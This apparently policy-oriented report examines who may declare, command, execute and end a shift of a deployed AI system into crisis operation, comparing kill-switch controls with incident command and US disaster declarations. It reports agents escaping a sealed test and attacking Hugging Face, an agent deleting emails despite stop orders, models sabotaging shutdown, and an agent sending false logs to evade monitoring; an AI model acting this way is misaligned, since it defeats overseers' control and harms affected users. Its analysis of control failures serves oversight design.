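# Who May Switch an AI Deployment Between Routine and Crisis Operation

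## Operating regimes, incident command and emergency declarations

An AI system in service works within limits set by its developer, which trains the model and usually hosts it, and by its deployer, which uses the model in a product or service. An emergency can make those limits wrong within minutes, either because the system is doing harm or because people need more from it than the limits allow. Someone then has to change the limits and later restore them.

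In 2026, American politicians discussed this problem mostly in terms of a "kill switch". In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But an emergency may call for changes other than a shutdown. Fire services, hospitals and governors have dealt for decades with the wider problem of who may decide what when the normal rules no longer fit, and they have a vocabulary for it.

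### The settings and the two directions of change

An operating regime is the settings under which a deployed AI system runs. It covers who uses the system, what actions it may take, which safeguards are on, how long it may carry on without checking back (its autonomy) and which steps need a person's approval. Routine operation is the regime that applies when nobody has recognised an emergency. Crisis operation is a temporary regime that people adopt because of an emergency, whether the AI system caused it or is needed to respond to it.

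Take an imaginary network of six hospitals whose AI assistant summarises records, drafts drug orders and proposes moving patients from one hospital to another. An earthquake strikes at night. One hospital loses power, the injured arrive at the other five, and the pharmacy's stock database stops updating. The network might change the assistant's regime like this:

| Setting | Routine operation | After the earthquake |
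|---|---|---|
| Users | The network's own staff | Volunteer nurses and ambulance crews as well, on temporary log-ins |
| Permitted actions | Summarise records, draft drug orders, propose transfers | Reserve beds directly; draft no drug orders until the stock data are current |
| Safeguards | A privacy filter shows a record only to the patient's own care team; a log keeps every query | The filter lets any emergency clinician see allergies and medication; the log stays on |
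| Autonomy | Stops after each task | Rebalances beds continuously and reports every fifteen minutes |
| Human approvals | A doctor and a bed manager approve each transfer | One doctor approves each transfer |

Most of these changes are expansive because they relax limits so that the system can do more or serve more people. The ban on drug orders is restrictive because it narrows what the system may do. The most restrictive change is a full halt. The same earthquake calls for both kinds of change on the same night, so the choice to loosen or tighten applies to each setting separately.

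Hospitals already distinguish between two kinds of expansion. ASPR's *Overview of MSCC, Emergency Management and the Incident Command System*, a handbook chapter from the US health department's emergency preparedness office, defines surge capacity as the ability to handle many more patients than usual, and surge capability as the ability to handle patients with unusual or very specialised needs. A hospital may need one without the other. During the SARS outbreak, many hospitals struggled with only a handful of highly contagious patients. Similarly, an AI assistant gains capacity when it serves ten times as many nurses, but gains a capability when it is allowed to reserve beds by itself. The case for allowing the first does little to support the second.

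Needless restriction and needless relaxation also cause different harms. If the network halts the assistant needlessly, nurses lose their bed planner while ambulances queue outside, but somebody can switch it on again. Opening patient records needlessly is harder to reverse, because strangers may already have read them. This suggests making restriction easy and relaxation harder, which is a sensible default for an assistant that people can do without. It is a worse default for one they have come to depend on, because patients can't recover the time they lose waiting in ambulances.

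### What the phrase "kill switch" runs together

"In a factory, it's one big switch," Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article for Scientific American in September 2026. Nitzberg called the AI version more an aspiration than a reality. The factory picture is worth a closer look, because the worker at the switch does several jobs at once. The worker sees a sleeve caught in a belt and concludes that this is an emergency, picks the remedy, cuts the power, and may later start the line again. With a deployed AI system, those jobs come apart into four powers:

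- Declaring: finding that the situation has changed enough to leave routine operation. The evidence or event that permits or requires this is the trigger.
- Commanding: setting the aims of the response and choosing which settings to change, and in what order.
- Executing: making the technical change.
- Ending: deciding that the crisis regime is over and what replaces it.

For the hospital network, a governor or county official might declare the disaster, and the network's emergency manager might command the response. The hospitals' own technicians can issue temporary log-ins, but perhaps only the developer's engineers, in another state, can loosen the privacy filter. The network's chief executive might decide when to return to routine operation.

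The plainest reason for the split is access. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owners" for those who have technical control over a given means of stopping a system. They may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. For example, a network operator can block an address, and whoever runs a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The paper calls for establishing, before anyone issues an order, where the incident originates, what the least disruptive measure to halt it is, who controls that measure, how officials can reach them, and how anyone will check that it worked. A cabinet secretary with every legal power to declare an emergency will seldom know the answers. These questions fall to the incident commander, who needs to be in direct contact with the engineers carrying out the measure to answer them.

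An order that ignores how it will be carried out can also have unintended effects. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, the company could not check nationality at scale, and the result was in effect a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. It faults current proposals for dwelling on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The criticism is fair, but even a perfect cut-off would not settle who may order its use. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) complains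 that lawmakers have left unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified.

The person best placed to run a crisis regime may not be a reliable judge of when to end it, because they often have an interest in the decision. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out to Hall that shutting down a system carries competitive and operational costs. A company that loses money for every hour of a halt has a reason to resume early. An official who has gained unusual powers has a reason to keep them, and a hospital whose staff like the looser assistant may never get round to tightening it.

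Dividing the powers slows decisions, because each division adds a telephone call. The factory switch works well because its operator doesn't have to call anyone first. Any scheme for AI needs rules for when one person may hold several of these powers and when different people must hold them. Firefighters had to settle a similar question in the 1970s.

### The Incident Command System

Over 13 days in 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. The agencies cooperated as well as they could, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, but poor communication and coordination hampered them. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists the organizational and communication problems: too many people reported to one supervisor, radios were incompatible, agencies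 used different words for the same things, lines of authority were unclear and, probably worst of all, objectives were unclear or unspecified.

Congress approved money for a remedy in 1971, and the following year state, county and city agencies joined the Forest Service in a programme called FIRESCOPE. The partners agreed common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of the new Incident Command System (ICS) on real fires in 1978. By 1981 the major fire agencies of Southern California were using it widely, and increasingly for incidents other than fires. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later built ICS into the National Incident Management System (NIMS), the country's common framework for handling emergencies. FEMA published NIMS in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017. Federal bodies must still use it. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin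 2026-01* (2026), for example, cites a statute and a presidential directive that require the department to do so.

FEMA's training course *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* sets out the main roles. The incident commander sets the objectives and is responsible for the whole response, within limits that a responsible executive sets in a delegation of authority. Four section chiefs may work under the commander. The Operations chief carries out the tactics. The Planning chief gathers information and prepares the incident action plan, which records the objectives and who is to do what. The Logistics chief supplies people, equipment and communications, and the Finance/Administration chief tracks costs and contracts. Separate officers handle public information, liaison with outside organisations, and safety. Under unity of command, each person reports to only one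 supervisor, so that nobody receives conflicting instructions.

In the terms of the hospital example, the incident commander commands and Operations executes. The Safety Officer mostly advises, but also has authority to stop an unsafe act immediately without taking over the response. ICS therefore gives more people the power to stop something than the power to direct the whole response. A deployer that let a night-shift engineer halt an assistant but not give it new permissions would be dividing authority in roughly the same way.

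ICS also guards against tasks being missed when work is divided. FEMA's *The Incident Command System* (2006), an older statement of the requirements, assigns any function without an activated post to the next level up and requires the organisation to drop posts it no longer needs. One person may do everything at first, and four sections may share the work a few hours later, without any task going unassigned. Command can also pass to someone else as an incident grows, through a transfer of command that includes a briefing and an announcement. Planning for demobilisation, the orderly return of people and equipment to where they came from, begins early in the incident. For an AI deployment, demobilisation must also cover the planned release of any special powers and permissions.

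From the outset, agencies wanted a system they could use on ordinary days as well as in major emergencies, and FEMA applies NIMS to traffic accidents and planned sporting events. Starting ICS therefore suspends no rules and confers no new legal powers. ICS offers a tested way of assigning jobs, but its wide adoption is only limited support for it, because good evidence that it improves the outcome of emergencies is still lacking.

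### Unified command and formal declarations

Some incidents fall to several organisations, none of which can lawfully give orders to the others. Under unified command, these organisations set joint objectives and direct one response under a single plan, while each keeps authority over, and responsibility for, its own people and resources. A developer, a hospital network and a regulator would be in a similar position.

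A declaration is a formal finding by a named official that an emergency exists. It brings specified powers into force, and its purpose is to make those exceptional powers depend on an act that can be traced to a particular person. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Incident Management System (NIMS)* (2026) quotes the compact under which American states help one another, which applies to disasters, including technological hazards, "duly declared by the Governor" of the affected state. Firefighters can take command of a fire long before a governor declares a disaster. An AI company can likewise separate taking command from declaring an emergency, and start organising a response before anyone has established that the situation justifies exceptional permissions.

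### Where the comparison with AI may fail

ICS began as a system for fighting fires, where responders can mark a boundary and set up a command post nearby. A misbehaving AI agent may be running on rented machines in several countries. Colgan and colleagues list five failures that could defeat an order to cut its power. One is that responders may struggle to physically locate the agent. Another is on-site backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one would be almost impossible.

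Medicine has faced a milder version of this problem. An epidemic has no defined scene, so ASPR adapted ICS into six tiers, from the single hospital up to the federal government, and emphasised each organisation's responsibility for managing its own part. The ICS roles can therefore work without a command post. But a hospital at least knows which patients are in its beds. Feldgoise and colleagues consider an agent that has escaped containment without its deployer's knowledge, in which case the organisation with the most responsibility may not know that it has an incident.

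Speed is a harder problem, because an agent that takes ten actions a second will have taken 9,000 by the time a conference call assembles 15 minutes later. Nitzberg worries that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Incident commanders are used to doing this in wildfires, but not to an emergency that can be over before the first briefing. The Safety Officer's standing authority helps a little, because the officer can act without asking permission, but a person still has to be watching.

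The AI system may also work against the people responding to it. A news story on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) recounts how OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and breached Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source developers. This does not establish that a model would resist an organised response, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the hazard is passive. Emergency managers have some experience with deliberate opponents, since ICS covers terrorist attacks as well as floods, but those opponents do not usually help draft the incident action plan, as an AI assistant might. After the earthquake, the hospital network can use its assistant to coordinate the response. If the assistant is the suspected cause of the incident, the network needs to have already set up radios, records and an off switch that the assistant cannot reach.

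## The controls that change a running AI system, and who holds them

An order to switch an AI system between routine and crisis operation takes effect only if somebody changes the software or hardware it runs on. Telling the system to behave differently is a much weaker measure. Early in 2026, an AI agent used by Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave as intended, deleted her emails in bulk. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told it not to act without her approval, and that it kept deleting despite repeated orders to stop until she cut it off.

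An agent combines a model, which produces text, with an ordinary program, which reads the text and acts on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of an email, where the model only writes a request to send it and the program that holds the account sends it. People can therefore stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. But an instruction to stop is only more text for the model to take into account. In experiments that Perez reviews, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that take priority over anything a user types. The situations were artificial, so the experiments show what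 models can do but not how often they do it in practice.

An AI system can also be too obedient. In one real deployment, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at his request. A usable control has to work regardless of what the model outputs, and it has to check the identity of the person using it.

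### From a filter to a full halt

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of ways to restrict a model after its release, from limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and uses to shutdown. It also borrows a cybersecurity routine of preparing, monitoring, executing and recovering. Both depend on the developer still controlling access to the model. Once anybody can download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer can enforce very little.

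The mildest control is a filter, which blocks or diverts some requests or answers and leaves everything else running. It is often a classifier, a separate model that sorts the requests or answers, and the developer normally runs it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, so one model ran under two regimes at once. Resetting an existing filter can be quick, but a new one takes time to train. The American government suspended foreign access on 12 June, citing a way around the safeguards, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier against that method.

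A rate limit caps how much the system does, such as prompts per hour or calls to outside software. The developer can impose one on all its customers at once, and a deployer can impose one on its own staff. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly cap and then finds that the old cap had kept customers from running agents for long stretches. When political operatives and hackers exploit the new agents, the company restores the cap but exempts safety-critical customers such as emergency services. The exemption works immediately only for customers the company had listed beforehand. For everyone else, both harmful and useful work continue more slowly.

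Taking away a tool is more drastic. The deployer usually decides which databases, browsers and accounts the program may reach, and the owner of each outside service can revoke the credential (a password or digital key) that lets the program in. Either can act within minutes if they know which credential to revoke, but they may not know. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about. The model and the remaining tools keep working after one tool is removed, so the program may retry, pick a substitute or send the task by another route.

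A required approval leaves every tool available but holds each action until a person approves it. The deployer usually sets it, and it is a real control only if the program itself withholds the action. Yue had only asked for one. Switching it on can be quick, but the system can then act only as fast as the approver. The approver may also be a weak check, because people lose concentration when they watch a process that rarely needs them, and they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Green, whose study of 41 oversight policies Perez cites, concluded that such policies rely on a check that people cannot perform. A doctor who has to approve two hundred transfers on the night of an earthquake will probably stop reading them. Any transfers the doctor approved an hour earlier will still go ahead.

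Blocking users requires knowing who they are. A developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but not the people who use an application that one of those customers has built. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June 2026. It had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to a news report that Perez cites. California law allows much longer, giving a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the required labelling of AI-made content, while the system keeps running for every other licensee.

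Rolling back replaces the current model with an older one, which the developer must have kept ready. The change takes time to spread. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 tells its developers to describe a rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint customers connect to. Service continues with a less capable model, provided the older version does not have the same fault. If it is unclear whether it does, O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing previous versions too.

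The next control is halting the system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. Neither had been out long enough for many customers to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worried in 2023 that companies would hesitate more once many customers depended on a model. OpenAI adopted a faster routine after its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor alerts staff, who pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

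Loosening a regime requires the cooperation of everyone who holds a relevant control. Suppose the hospital network wants its assistant to reserve beds directly. The developer's filter has to allow the request, the network has to switch on the tool, and whoever runs the bed register has to issue a credential that allows changes. Any one of them can block the expansion by doing nothing, or reverse it later without the others. An emergency plan that relies on such expansions therefore needs everyone's agreement in advance. A full halt is also hard, because no single holder can reach everything that is running.

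### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six sites at which people can halt an agentic system, and none of them stops the whole of it.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as it generates new output | Model provider | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | A program that may retry or find another route |
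| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud operator | A model still open to others, and a program that can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | A program still running, with requests to its tools already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who acquires them and not how they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | All outside effects, and possibly damaged logs |

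The control in the processor row barely exists yet. Engineers have proposed chips that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation. This would reverse the usual default, in which machines keep running unless someone stops them. Whoever renews the authorisation would have a great deal of power, and the proposals leave open whether that should be the manufacturer or a regulator.

The list is also incomplete. In the July incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not change. Perez points out that closing the store would have been another way to intervene. Instead, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and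 OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An organisation under attack can block access to its own systems without anyone's permission, but it cannot stop the agents from trying elsewhere.

Where to intervene depends on the incident. *AI Kill Switches* lists options for stopping a criminal who misuses a commercial model, including blocking an internet address, the account's access or the program wrapped around the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, with more coordination among those who control them and more disruption to bystanders.

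Halting the agent at all six sites would prevent further actions but would not undo finished ones, whose effects are already in other people's systems. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox, a payment has reached another bank, and a changed record stays changed. If the hospital network halts its assistant, the beds it reserved stay reserved and the ambulances it redirected are still on the road. Staff then have to find out what the assistant did and reverse it by hand. They need its logs for that, and cutting the power first may destroy them.

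The order of the steps therefore matters, as it does in a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed provides for a halt at several sites at once. Good design can prevent some of the damage. A bank can hold an agent's transfers for a set period before they settle, deletions can stay recoverable for a while, and an institution can keep copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them. Such delays are a drawback in an emergency, so Perez would use them only for actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

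### What has stopped harmful systems so far

Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to see how often anyone uses such controls. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules, then had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. Excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

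In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the coding rules count a stop only if it interrupted the harm. A fatal crash that was over in a second therefore counts as "no stop", and so does the case of a shopping-centre security robot that ran into a small child, even though the centre withdrew its robots within days. The database also collects things that went wrong, so a control that worked without incident is less likely to appear in it, and the study can't be used to estimate how often controls fail.

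The 241 stops are more informative about who acts:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

Institutions account for 209 of the 241. The device that the phrase "kill switch" brings to mind was the least common.

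The models also classified each incident by whether a stop had been feasible, and classified none as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had one available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had one. Perez attributes 506 of these to a lack of legal or institutional authority, including the power to compel, and 126 to a lack of technology. American courts, for example, used the COMPAS software for years to assess whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

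The split between 506 and 126 is uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. There is no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

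A coding convention matters more than any of this. It counted harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. But the coding rules also state that reliably screening such content beforehand is not technically feasible, so a reader could fairly call many of these gaps technical. Perez recoded as technical the 78 cases that the convention had decided after the models disagreed, which lowered the legal share from 80% to 68%. But the models had also applied the convention themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Recoding all 249 as technical would leave 257 legal gaps and 375 technical ones. This is a harsh test, but it reverses the headline result, which therefore depends on how deepfakes and similar content are classified.

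The pattern reverses for the systems that matter most to crisis operation. Among agentic systems, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in 5. For physical harms, the figures were 51 and 13. Perez had not planned this breakdown, and the models agreed less on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. The numbers are also small, and of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents like the hospital's assistant. Still, the direction is plausible, since a law can require a company to switch off a chatbot but cannot make a car able to detect a lorry. Deployers of agents would be unwise to assume that a working control exists and that only permission to use it is in doubt.

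### Cutting the power

People who doubt the other controls often fall back on electricity. Colgan and colleagues, at Brown University, place it at the bottom of their list of preferences, as the sixth rung on a ladder of escalating responses:

1. The developer and deployer monitor the system. The agent may conceal what it does, or nobody may be watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects it from the network and revokes its credentials. It may hold others.
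3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may be running on machines the developer does not control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. Authorities compel network companies to cut the facility off. One missed connection is enough to defeat them.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the power. Backup supplies may take over, or the agent may have computing power abroad.

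Their example shows how the early rungs can fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and begins to extract payments. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing.

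Colgan and colleagues think that authorities would most want a power cut in the middle range of cases, where an agent is dangerous but runs on identifiable hardware. In a civilisational emergency, people might disregard the legal obstacles, and a power cut would not stop an agent that can move to new machines faster than anyone can issue an order. Even in the middle range, the order could fail because of backup power, legal and institutional uncertainties, or difficulty finding the agent. Finding the machines is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. If the companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court, with cutting grid power as a weak fallback.

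The Brown researchers complain that policy proposals concentrate on who decides and neglect how decisions are carried out, a criticism that best fits this end of the ladder. The AI Kill Switch Act lists technical measures, such as stopping the model from producing output and ending access, but none that covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. The researchers also give four reasons why the earlier rungs might fail: the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the agent has compromised the controls, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable agent could bring about all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. Better equipment would help with some of these failures, but people would still have to judge when to use it.

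## How disaster law decides who may declare an emergency

American disaster law divides the judgement about when an emergency exists between a state's governor and the president. Under the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act of 1988 (the Stafford Act), the governor asks for federal help and the president decides whether to give it. The Act covers money, supplies and staff after storms, floods and earthquakes, so much of its detail is irrelevant to software. But it also specifies who may find that an emergency exists, on what evidence, and which powers follow.

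### From the storm to the president

In August 2026, storms and floods damaged 4,519 residential buildings in Illinois. Szalinski (2026), in *Documents show state's disaster request met FEMA's threshold*, reports that the state went through every step of the process for requesting federal help.

The U.S. Code's *Procedure for declaration* (2021) requires a governor to respond under state law and put the state's emergency plan into effect before the state can receive federal help. Illinois activated its emergency operations centre and spent $2.2 million on staff, expertise and equipment without needing federal permission.

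Federal and state officials then normally assess the damage together. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Management and Assistance* requires at least one representative of each government on the assessment team, and FEMA must discuss the findings with the state and reconcile any differences. In Illinois, FEMA assessed the damage to public property remotely, and the state asked for an in-person inspection.

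The governor has 30 days from the incident to send the president a request. The governor must find that an effective response is beyond the capabilities of the state and its local governments, and that federal help is necessary to supplement what they, relief organisations and insurers can provide. The request must also describe what the state has already committed, estimate the damage and the help needed, and promise that the state will pay its share of the cost, usually 25%. This cost share discourages exaggeration a little, because a larger request commits more of the state's own money.

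FEMA's regional office analyses a governor's request, the agency's head adds a recommendation, and the president grants or refuses it. The president can also respond to a request for a major disaster declaration with a lesser emergency declaration, but cannot declare a major disaster when the governor asked only for an emergency declaration. After a refusal, the governor has 30 days to appeal to the president and can do so only once.

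### Measuring whether a state is overwhelmed

"Beyond the capabilities of the state" is a loose standard, so FEMA uses damage per resident as a rough measure. The regulation starts from $1 of public damage per state resident and adjusts that amount for inflation every year. FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds* lists $1.89 for the 2025 fiscal year. According to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), the figure has been $2.01 since 1 October 2026, with a separate indicator of $5.03 per resident for each county. A state of ten million people would need about $20.1 million in damage to reach the statewide figure.

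FEMA also considers factors other than the statewide damage figure. Severe damage in one county can justify help even if the statewide figure is low. FEMA subtracts insurance coverage from the damage it counts. It also considers whether the state has had other disasters in the past year, and whether the state had taken precautions that reduced the damage. If FEMA ignored those precautions, a state that had enforced a good building code might lose federal help because its buildings suffered less damage.

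Illinois's request for a disaster declaration failed even though the state reported $27.6 million in damage, above the indicator of $24.9 million, and four of the eight counties in the request met their local thresholds. A FEMA spokesperson did not explain why. Indiana had received a major disaster declaration on 25 August for damage from the same weather system. Exceeding the indicator supports a request but does not oblige the President to grant it. FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared* says every declaration is made "solely at the discretion of the President".

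### Emergencies, major disasters and the faster routes

Emergency and major disaster declarations differ in what can justify them and how much help they release. A president can sometimes declare an emergency without a request, but declaring a major disaster always requires one from a governor or the chief executive of a tribe, according to *Stafford Act*, a page from FEMA's training material.

| | Emergency | Major disaster |
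|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Any occasion on which the president finds that federal help is needed to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe | A natural event, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, that has done damage beyond state and local capacity |
| Declaration before the event | Possible | Not possible |
| Declaration without a request | Possible if the main responsibility is federal | Not possible |
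| Help released | Mostly debris removal and protective measures, up to $5 million unless the president reports the excess to Congress | Also a wide range of aid to households, and permanent repairs to roads, utilities and public buildings |

A faulty AI system that crippled a state's hospitals could probably qualify as an emergency, but it would hardly count as a major disaster unless it caused a fire, flood or explosion.

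The exception to the request rule covers subjects for which the federal government has exclusive or preeminent responsibility. FEMA must still consult the governor if practicable. President Bill Clinton used the exception after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and President Donald Trump used it for COVID-19 in March 2020.

A governor can also ask for an emergency declaration before a hurricane arrives. The request has to identify urgent protective needs that the state cannot meet, and the help is usually in kind, such as staff, equipment, supplies and transport for an evacuation. If a catastrophe is obvious, the governor can send a shortened request without a damage estimate and file the full paperwork later. The president's declaration will then generally cover only emergency work and measures to reduce future risk, with more aid to follow once the damage has been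 assessed. Even before any declaration, FEMA can send the military to clear wreckage and temporarily restore essential services, if the governor asks and the work is needed to protect life and property. That work must end within ten days.

Under all these shortcuts, a governor with little evidence can get help quickly, but the help is narrower or shorter than what is available after a full assessment. The same approach would suit an AI deployment. A night manager with one alarming report might get an hour of extra permissions for one task, while longer or broader permissions would require better evidence.

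### What a declaration releases

A declaration gives a president a list of specific powers, not general charge of a state. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal emergency assistance*, the president may direct federal agencies to support state and local efforts with their existing authorities and resources, coordinate relief, and provide technical advice, among other powers. A FEMA official then decides which kinds of help apply in which areas, and the agency publishes the areas in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The state and FEMA sign an agreement that sets the incident period, and federal money can pay only for harm from that incident or for measures taken in anticipation of it.

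This makes the powers fairly easy to trace, since anyone can find out who asked, who agreed, which counties the declaration covers and what the federal government may do there. The weak point is the president's own decision, because the regulations do not require the president to give reasons. The governor must support a request with findings and figures, and FEMA must base its recommendation on a finding, but if the request fails, FEMA only has to tell the governor that it did not justify using the Act. The *Disaster Declaration Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill from April 2026, would create a procedure for Congress to reverse a president's refusal to declare a major disaster.

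The Stafford Act also deals with an easier problem than a rule for AI would, because a mistaken declaration mostly wastes public money. If a hospital network mistakenly loosens its assistant's privacy filter, any harm falls on patients, who took no part in the request or the decision. Having one person request the change and another approve it protects patients only if the approver has some responsibility for them. A head of emergency medicine who approves a request from the emergency manager may want the extra beds just as badly as the manager does.

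### Delay and refusal

Requiring a second official's approval can delay a declaration. In *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*, an Associated Press analysis of data going back to 1989, Lieb and Wildeman (2026) found that Trump has taken an average of a month and a half to approve major disaster requests in his second term. The wait from disaster to approval has often exceeded two months, because officials first need several weeks to inspect the damage and submit a request.

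Much of this delay comes from how the president uses the power. The division of roles was essentially the same under George H.W. Bush, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama, who all averaged less than two weeks, and in Trump's first term, when the average was about three weeks. The White House told Lieb and Wildeman that Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than any previous administration, to make sure federal money supplements what states spend. But the regulations set deadlines only for the governor, so they give a state no remedy if the president's review takes months.

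The wait also does less harm than one might expect from the averages, because the state can rescue people and clear roads in the meantime. It does the most harm during recovery, when households are waiting for money for lodging and repairs, and local officials may put off rebuilding because they don't know whether they will be reimbursed. An AI deployment can tolerate less delay. A hospital that needs looser permissions tonight gains nothing from receiving them in six weeks, so any scheme that requires outside approval needs an official on call and a time limit for the answer.

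Discretion also creates a risk of favouritism. Lieb and Wildeman found that in his second term Trump had approved 80% of requests from Republican governors and about 60% of those from Democrats. A Politico analysis cited by Szalinski found a much wider gap, with approval rates of 89% for Republican states and 23% for Democratic ones. The White House denies any politicisation. Approval rates alone can't show whether there was favouritism, because they don't adjust for how severe each disaster was, and Trump had decided only about 90 requests by July. But favouritism is hard to rule out when a president doesn't have to explain why he refused a request that meets the indicator. Whoever decides whether to relax an AI system's limits in an emergency should have to record the reason, even when they refuse.

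### Hurricane Katrina

A quick declaration can also fail to settle who is in charge. On 27 August 2005, two days before Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana, President George W. Bush declared an emergency there at the request of Governor Kathleen Blanco. He declared a major disaster on the day of landfall. The levees in New Orleans failed, and for days people waited on rooftops and in the Superdome stadium while federal, state and local officials argued over authority.

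The sharpest dispute was over who commanded the troops. The Louisiana National Guard answered to Blanco and the regular army to Bush. The White House proposed a single commander for both forces, but Blanco refused to give up control of the Guard. Bush then sent more than 7,000 active-duty troops under a separate chain of command. The declarations had released federal money and staff but had not given the president command of the state's forces.

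In a legal report that autumn, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that either kind of declaration needs a governor's request unless the emergency mainly involves federal interests. Congress kept that rule, but in 2006 it allowed the federal government, once a president has made a declaration, to send urgent help without waiting for the state to ask for each item. Waiting for those requests had worked badly in Louisiana, where some of the officials responsible for making them had no working telephones. Congress also gave presidents more freedom to use troops in a disaster without a governor's consent, but governors of both parties objected, and it repealed that change in 2008.

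The equivalent failure in an AI deployment would be a declaration that allows "emergency permissions" without naming who may use them. The network's emergency manager might tell the assistant to reserve beds across all six hospitals while the chief of one hospital orders staff to ignore those reservations. Both could reasonably believe the declaration supported them.

### The European Union's crisis mechanism for platforms

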